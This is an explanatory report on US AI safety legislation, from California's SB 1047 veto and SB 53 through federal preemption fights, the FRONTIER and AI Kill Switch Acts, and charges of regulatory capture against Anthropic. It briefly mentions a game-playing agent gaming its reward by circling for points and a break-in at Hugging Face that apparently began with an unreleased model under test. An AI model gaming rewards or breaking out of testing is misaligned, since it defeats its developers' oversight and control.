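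Opposition from congressional Democrats mattered more, because Newsom could not dismiss it as an industry complaint. Eight of them wrote to him on August 15. Four days later Lofgren and Anna Eshoo (2024) asked the speaker of the Assembly to reject even the amended bill. They argued that the science of testing models was too immature to support a legal duty, and that legislators should deal with demonstrated harms such as scams and non-consensual pornography before speculative ones. They also made a new version of the capture argument. Wiener's supporters kept saying that only a few large companies would have to comply, and Lofgren and Eshoo replied that those companies would then shape how the state enforced the law.

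That warning is fair and applies to nearly every regulator of a concentrated industry. But their remedy, a way for small firms to meet the same requirements as large ones, would have extended regulation to the start-ups that other opponents wanted to protect.

Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "more harmful than helpful" to her aims for AI in California, as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Politico had suggested that she wanted to hurt Wiener because he might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. She told KQED that her objection had nothing to do with elections. Whatever her motive, Lofgren and Eshoo made much the same case, and neither had a daughter who might run for the seat.

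Democrats in Sacramento mostly voted for SB 1047, although prominent Democrats in Washington opposed it. KQED reported that the Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill on party lines. The full Assembly then passed it 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

### Could founders have gone to prison?

On August 2 Andreessen Horowitz (2024) defended its public claim that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on startups and their founders". A stronger claim also circulated, that a founder could go to prison for failing to predict how a stranger would misuse a model.

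The claim had a basis in the bill's text at the time. Perjury is a felony in California, and a chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might cause and whether the protocol might fail to prevent them. Andreessen Horowitz argued that these were judgements rather than facts, so an officer who left out a remote danger might face prosecution. But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an officer would not commit it by making an honest forecast that turned out wrong or because a customer committed a crime.

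The rule also applied to very few founders. Andreessen Horowitz replied that early start-ups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, but its evidence was that some had raised that much from investors. A company can raise $100 million and spend far less than that on training any one model. The firm also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. But the June text put the duties on a "developer", which meant only someone who trained a covered model from scratch or fine-tuned one beyond the threshold.

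Andreessen Horowitz's criticism was stronger for fine-tuned models than for new ones. The firm compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s that would have treated a modern smartphone as a supercomputer. The comparison fails for new models because they also had to cost more than $100 million to be covered, so the law would stop covering a 10²⁶-operation model as computing became cheaper. The fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations originally had no cost condition. If 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million in 2024, then 3 × 10²⁵ cost about $30 million, and a few years of falling prices could have made that affordable for a medium-sized start-up. The $10 million minimum added in August fixed this problem.

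The August amendments removed the perjury clause, so the claim was out of date well before Newsom had to sign or veto the bill. An officer who deliberately lied to the attorney general might still have broken California's existing law on false documents, but SB 1047 created no new crime.

### Would it have banned open models?

No clause in SB 1047 prohibited a developer from publishing a model's weights. Much of the alarm was about the "kill switch", the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, because a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The June text defined a full shutdown as covering "a covered model" without specifying whose, so Andreessen Horowitz could argue from the literal wording that the duty had no limit. But the same text classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, and it counted derivatives only if the developer controlled them.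 The final text limited the definition to covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

The harder problem was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which included the risk from what other people might do to the model after release. A developer that releases its weights cannot watch for attempts to get round its safeguards, as a company with private weights can, and removing the safeguards takes little work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (pieces of text), with leaked figures that put GPT-4's training at about 13 trillion tokens. The first number is about one 65-millionth of the second. Yet the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had done fine-tuning equal to nearly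 a third of the initial training. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across that range of fine-tuning.

Wiener later softened this by requiring developers to take reasonable care rather than give guarantees, and by holding them responsible only for harm that their model had materially enabled. The developer of an open model could have argued that the model gave criminals little they could not get elsewhere. That would probably have been true in 2024, as the federal review of open models that July suggested. It would not be true of an open model that could really help someone make a pathogen, and the bill would have made publishing such a model unlawful.

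The bill could eventually have banned the most dangerous open models, but not open models in general. People who think such dangerous models are imaginary reasonably saw a drawback with no benefit. For Wiener's supporters, the bill's purpose was to stop the release of a model that could help kill thousands of people. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that a developer in another state could publish the same weights and Californians would still download them. That is a good argument for a federal law, but Congress was not close to passing one.

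### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) took the danger seriously. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a state-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days.

Newsom argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a company used a model. A large system would face strict standards even for trivial tasks, while a small one could make important decisions about people without falling under the bill.

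The point about small models is partly right. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations that brought a model under the law, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million condition. If someone had found a way to train a dangerous model for $20 million, the law would not have covered it. But this is an odd reason for a veto, because a law that misses some dangerous models can still help with the ones it covers, and the usual response to a gap is to widen the law.

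The objection about use is stronger for other kinds of AI. The risk from a system that screens job applicants or reads medical scans depends on where someone installs it, so it makes sense to regulate a hospital's system more strictly than one that recommends films. Context is much less useful to a regulator concerned about biological weapons, because a person who wants to culture a pathogen would ask the same general chatbot that other people use for recipes. That risk depends on what the model can do. In 2024 the amount of training was a crude guide to a model's abilities, but a developer knew it in advance.

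Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, but he never named an alternative trigger. Wiener answered that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported.

### The laws that passed

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 around these ideas. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records a Senate vote of 37 to 0, but Wiener added the main disclosure duties after that vote, in July. SB 1047 had also begun with a near-unanimous Senate vote, so the SB 53 vote is weak evidence that the opposition had disappeared.

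Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He therefore accepted a law that regulates by size and focuses even more narrowly on the largest companies. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 in the duties it imposes. It requires these companies to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, but it has no duty of reasonable care, no compulsory audit, no shutdown requirement and no power to stop a release. One defense of Newsom is that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light. The duties may also have bothered him, or the people lobbying him, more than the threshold did.

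New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with provisions closer to SB 1047, including a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, was running for Congress by the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Hochul signed on the condition that legislators rewrite much of it to match California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

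| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute; fine-tuning above 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Same, with a $10 million floor for fine-tuning | 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53 |
| Main duties | Protocol giving "reasonable assurance", shutdown, audits from 2028, incident reports in 72 hours | Published protocol, reasonable care, shutdown, audits from 2026, incident reports in 72 hours | Published framework, incident reports in 15 days, whistleblower protection | Published framework, incident reports in 72 hours |
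| Can the law block a release? | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | No |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30%; perjury for false certification | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Industry support | Some start-ups; Anthropic only if amended | Musk; Anthropic with reservations | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, both also asking for a federal law |

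In 2026 the state-level effort reached Illinois with SB 315. Two other California bills addressed who checks a developer's work, which SB 53 had left open. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Anthropic had mentioned similar private regulators to Newsom as one way to give developers an incentive. The danger is that developers pay the certifiers and choose the lenient ones. AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, addressed part of that problem by requiring AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct.

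### What the safety coalition lost and gained

Amodei's letter to Newsom provides a useful test of SB 53 because he wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. He wanted openness about developers' safety practices, an incentive for those practices to work, and as little needless burden as possible. SB 53 does well on openness and burden but does little about the incentive. Amodei had warned that with disclosure alone, a company could publish a very weak plan and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 does make a company follow its plan, but a weak plan is easy to follow, and a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a plan.

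SB 1047 was vetoed, but SB 53 became law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright. OpenAI, which had told Wiener in 2024 to leave frontier models to the federal government, supported New York's law a year later and was endorsing California bills by September 2026. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face probably explains those later endorsements more than the veto does. Most of the venture investors remained opposed and focused on persuading Congress to override state laws.

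In August 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo told the Assembly that they would support SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its public computing cluster for researchers, and they praised its new reporting requirements. SB 53 kept all of these. If Wiener had offered only those provisions in 2024, Newsom might well have signed them a year earlier. But few of the bill's opponents were asking for a disclosure law before they had a liability law to compare it with, so although the veto was a clear defeat on liability, SB 1047 probably made a disclosure law easier to pass.

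## The attempts to override state AI laws

In 2025, the companies that had been fighting individual state AI bills asked Congress to block them all. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. AI safety groups opposed the moratorium alongside Republican governors, labour unions and some of Trump's most loyal supporters.

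### The ten-year moratorium

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, floated the idea of overriding state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025. The proposal was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also pushed for it.

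The House passed the budget bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Members were voting on a huge tax and spending package, so the result is weak evidence of their views on AI. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, then a close ally of Trump, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill.

The Senate had to redesign the moratorium because Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority but requires each provision to affect federal spending or revenue. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, the Commerce Committee's June 5 text linked the ten-year moratorium to $500 million of new funding for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that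 lack them.

This helped with the procedure but increased political opposition. Some Republican senators disliked putting popular internet grants at risk, Axios (2025) reported, and others thought their own states already had valuable AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had banned unauthorised AI imitations of musicians' voices the year before. She argued that the Senate text would also undermine state laws on consumer privacy and children's safety online.

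In the last days of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws. Critics pointed out that the exemption did not cover laws that placed an undue burden on AI systems, so companies could challenge a law in court on that ground. According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, the deal had some momentum until Blackburn backed out and joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the moratorium. Cruz then withdrew the compromise. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that he blamed China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, but not the many Republican officials who had opposed him.

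The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because nobody had much to gain by defending the moratorium after the deal collapsed. Republicans held 53 seats, so four defectors were enough to defeat it.

### A coalition that agreed on one vote

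Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy. They and their allies had quite different reasons:

- Republican governors and state legislators objected that Congress was taking a power that belonged to the states. Greene gave the same reason.
- Some Republican senators also feared a spread of deepfakes and the loss of jobs, The Markup (2025) reported.
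- Attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, and the moratorium would have taken away some of the laws they use.
- Democrats such as Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington wanted states to keep their rules on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.
- Child-safety groups wanted to keep state protections for minors online.
- Unions wanted states to stay free to protect workers. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, repeated this objection to a narrower bill in 2026.
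- Safety groups expected Congress to be too slow. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that ten years was far too long for a technology that changes so fast. He would have preferred a federal transparency standard.

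Each of them could oppose the moratorium without asking what the others wanted, but writing a law together would be much harder. Shuler opposes federal preemption of state rules on both the development and the use of AI, while Anthropic would accept it in return for its proposed federal veto over dangerous models. A governor who objects to federal power might like that veto even less than the moratorium.

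The compromise with Blackburn also showed how to split the coalition. Cruz offered exemptions to people worried about children and musicians but nothing to those worried about bioweapons. If he had made the exemptions more secure, he might have kept Blackburn's support and won.

### The case for one national standard

The most practical reason to want a single law is the difficulty of complying with many different state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A start-up with ten employees can't hire lawyers to follow them all, as a large company can. State rules can also conflict. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith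 (2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. Schruers expects some small services to leave states where compliance is too difficult.

CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This estimate weakens the compliance argument, because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that revenue depends on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

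Supporters of preemption also argue that state AI laws reach across state lines. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can set the rules for the whole country, even though voters in other states have no say in who governs it. This is a good argument for letting Congress decide how companies train and test models. It is weaker in court, where companies rely on the "dormant" commerce clause, a doctrine that limits state interference with interstate trade. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states.

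The last argument is national security. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Like Andreessen's argument about China, this is much weaker against disclosure rules, which hardly slow a developer down. But the federal government has classified information that the states lack and that is needed to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

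These are all arguments for a federal rule, but the moratorium did not include one. General laws against fraud and negligence would still have applied, but no law would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans or report dangerous incidents. Supporters could reply that a pause would give Congress time to write a proper standard. But it would also have removed the industry's main reason to want one. Companies that face fifty state laws may accept audits in exchange for a single federal law, but they would have much less reason to bargain once the moratorium had blocked those laws.

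The patchwork is also thinner for frontier safety than the count of 1,134 bills suggests, since New York rewrote its law to match California's.

Preemption can be partial. A federal "floor" sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a "ceiling" stops them from going further. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts settle any direct conflicts. Industry correctly objects that fifty states could still add fifty different requirements on top, which is why the negotiations in late 2026 are mostly about whether to set a floor or a ceiling.

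### Trump's executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025 by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on that list would become ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, which are not spent on building networks. Other agencies had to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or promised not to enforce the ones they had. Trump also asked two advisers to draft a preemption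 bill.

The order names only one state law, a 2024 Colorado act against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that disfavour people by race, sex or another protected trait. But the order could also affect safety laws, because it required the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and California's SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override state ones.

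Like Cruz, Trump made an exception for children, so the draft bill could not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. This limit applied only to the draft bill, not to the task force.

An executive order can override state law only if Congress has given the president that power. The office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, made this point the day after the signing, and Butler made it within days. Trump's lawyers evidently knew it too, because the order does not declare any state law void. The task force has to persuade a judge, and Commerce may withhold broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Five months before the order, the Senate had refused to put a similar condition on new broadband funds. That refusal concerned different money, so it would not settle a lawsuit, but it would be unlikely to help the administration.

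The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has an even harder case to make. Trump told it to explain when its power over deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful output. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, and courts can disagree. Colorado had already repealed its law by the time of the vote, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

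### Colorado and Minnesota in court

Elon Musk's xAI had sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, over the law, which was due to take effect on June 30. xAI claimed the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change what its chatbot, Grok, says. It also argued that the law covered any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

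Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. It alleged that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department did not tell Axios whether the case was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

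No court ruled on any of this. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on notices to consumers, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had expressed public reservations when he signed the original law, so the lawsuit may only have hastened a rewrite that would have happened anyway. Still, the one law the order named was replaced without the order's supporters having to win in court. A state legislature that expects to pay for years of litigation may well prefer a weaker law, even if it thinks it would win.

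Minnesota still banned services that turn a real person's photograph into a sexual image, passing a law in May with civil penalties of up to $500,000. The state Senate approved it unanimously, and all but one House member supported it. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on August 1, and the Justice Department backed the company in a court filing, arguing that the law also covered constitutionally protected conduct.

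On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban while the case continues. He found that xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. He has not decided whether the law is constitutional. The filing was a politically strange choice for an administration that needs votes from people like Blackburn. It gave child-safety groups a reason to doubt that Trump's exception for children would protect the laws they care about.

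Both cases concern harms that safety advocates rarely campaign on, so neither tests whether a state may require a frontier developer to publish its safety plans.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt to write a federal standard began with the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight. Large developers could face penalties of $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The AFL-CIO attacked the draft's three-year freeze on state laws governing AI development, while a safety group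 quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

A single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. They introduced the safety rules on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). California's SB 53 does not include this power.

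In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They would keep their rules for companies that use AI, their protections for minors and their general laws. This was a much better offer to safety advocates than the moratorium, because stronger federal rules would replace the state rules it blocked. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest set of federal AI rules yet proposed.

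*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The midterm elections changed the negotiations before either took place. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would make the bill's standards a minimum rather than a maximum, so that stricter state laws would survive. She had needed Republican votes to pass anything in July, but her party will control the House in January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

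### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on the same day in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million from outside customers in the previous year. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Developers that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a shutdown requirement with the same $100 million threshold.

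Lieu's bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. An incident is reportable only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system the developer offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu could fix this by extending the bill to internal models, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency power already covers.

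In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He also warns that companies would meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. The first point is a good one for fast attacks, but a shutdown order could still help with a system that keeps causing harm for days. The second applies to almost any safety standard, and without a legal minimum developers can do even less.

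The power to switch off a company's main product would also give the government a very effective way to punish the company. The bill requires Homeland Security to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials first, but they all work for the same president.

Safety groups including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation support the bill, according to *Vilja tryggja að hægt sé að óvirkja gervigreindina* in the Icelandic outlet Vísir. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. It was still in committee in late November.

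### The next Congress

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after an election campaign in which rival AI super PACs spent money on these questions. They can block any preemption bill they dislike, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they need four Republican senators to pass their own. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means winning over 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to push legislators towards lighter rules.

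Democrats also disagree about how far to go. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and won a seat in the House in November, proposes fines, whistleblower protection and safety standards verified by outsiders. Lieu would let federal rules displace weaker state rules but opposes preventing states from setting stricter ones. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, thinks disclosure and outside audits could move quickly because large developers and safety advocates both support them.

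At a conference in Washington on December 1, Butler did not expect Trump to sign an AI bill within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one. Schruers expected some action but doubted it would be comprehensive. Delay is worse for the industry than for the states, because until Congress acts, state laws stand unless a court strikes them down. Democrats will also soon hold 30 governorships, six more than before the election. Companies that want one national law will probably have to offer more for it than they did in 2025.

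Some of the new state laws will come from Republicans. Earlier in 2026, Fiefia withdrew a Utah bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He plans to bring it back in the coming session.

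## The charge that safety advocacy serves commercial rivals

On October 14, 2025, two months before Trump signed his order against state AI laws, his adviser David Sacks blamed Anthropic for those laws and accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The same month, several nonprofits complained publicly about subpoenas (legal demands for documents) from OpenAI, which suspected that Elon Musk or another competitor was behind their criticism. Sacks and OpenAI both treated arguments about safety as cover for commercial interests.

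### Clark's essay and Sacks's answer

Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former technology journalist. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) is a talk he gave at a conference in Berkeley. In it, he compared humanity to a child who is frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and sees only clothes on a chair. He said that people who look closely at AI instead find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and that he was "deeply afraid".

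One reason was that AI systems can pursue goals their developers never intended. In 2016, when Clark and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they published a video of a program playing a boat-racing game. The program was rewarded for points, so it drove in circles through the same high-scoring barrel instead of finishing the race, hitting walls and catching fire each time. Clark also worried that AI systems had started to write some of the code for their successors. He noted that Anthropic's latest model sometimes behaved as if it knew it was a tool, but said his policy views did not depend on whether AI is conscious.

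Clark's language was alarming, but he asked for very little regulation. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share data about jobs, users' mental health and misaligned systems. One passage does give Sacks's charge some support, though. Clark expected a crisis and wanted policy ideas ready for it, saying that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Lobbyists of every kind prepare for crises, but an executive who says this about his own industry should expect people to ask what his company would gain.

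Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. This is the weakest part of his charge. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to hiring. Anthropic had refused to support SB 1047, the most ambitious of the safety bills, until Scott Wiener weakened it. It endorsed SB 53, but Wiener based that bill on advice from academics whom Governor Newsom had consulted.

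The accusation of fear-mongering is harder to judge because Sacks never claimed that the dangers were imaginary. In May 2025 he said on the All-In podcast that mass unemployment and a superintelligence beyond human control were "legitimate things to worry about", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which takes his side. He complained that Anthropic exaggerated these dangers far beyond the evidence and had an agenda. A year later he described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon" but still compared the mood around AI to a moral panic, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

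By December 2026 Sacks was warning that a company might train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein". He cannot easily give that warning and also dismiss Clark's description of AI as a creature as fear-mongering. Sacks could reply that Anthropic is creating the danger it warns about, but that would be a reason for more outside scrutiny of Anthropic.

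The boat video is some evidence that Clark and Amodei are sincere, because they were worrying about misdirected AI systems years before they had a company to protect. But the charge of capture can be true even if they are sincere, as Yandle's Baptists were, because a company can profit from a rule it believes in.

### Amodei's reply

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei responded to Sacks's post with a statement a week later, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

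*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) does not mention Sacks by name. Much of it describes Anthropic's good relations with the government, including its two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. That may have reassured officials who doubted the company's loyalty, but it has little bearing on the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can be on good terms with a government and still want rules that hurt its competitors.

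His best argument was that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for developers with revenue below $500 million. Anthropic's own revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, so it did not benefit from the exemption. A company that wanted to burden start-ups with paperwork would be unlikely to propose exempting them.

Amodei also argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This is less convincing, because start-ups that train their own models compete with Anthropic. The company could want the customers who build apps on Claude, its AI model, to thrive and still be pleased if fewer companies trained models.

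He added that the real threat to American leadership was the sale of advanced chips to China. Restricting these sales would help Anthropic commercially more clearly than SB 53 does, because Chinese developers compete with it and depend on chips they cannot make themselves. However, Anthropic had also stopped selling its services to companies under Chinese control, which cost it revenue.

The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", according to Fortune (2025), and disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. In December Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties on what Jones (2025) called a "relationship-repair tour". The improvement in relations did not last, at least with Sacks.

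### The "DMV for AI"

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new body to test the most advanced AI models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would pay for the new body, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. It would test for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and for deceptive behaviour.

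At first, developers would submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The requirement would cover open and closed models from any country, but not start-ups or academic systems. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026).

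Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, attacked the idea in August. He called it a "DMV for AI", predicting that models would wait for tests as Americans queue for driving licences at state motor vehicle departments. He called the comparison with FINRA a "fig leaf" for a government regulator and said the result would be "pure regulatory capture". Freedom Bunker quotes him attributing the plan to both Amodei and Hassabis and calling it a repackaged "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs.

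Sacks was partly right about the plan's origins. Hassabis had discussed it with Amodei and considered it "very compatible" with Amodei's ideas. But Amodei had proposed a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the legal power to block unsafe models, rather than an industry-funded body. The administration was also working on a similar plan to Hassabis's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had praised Hassabis's version, so Sacks disagreed with part of the administration he advised and most of the industry's leaders.

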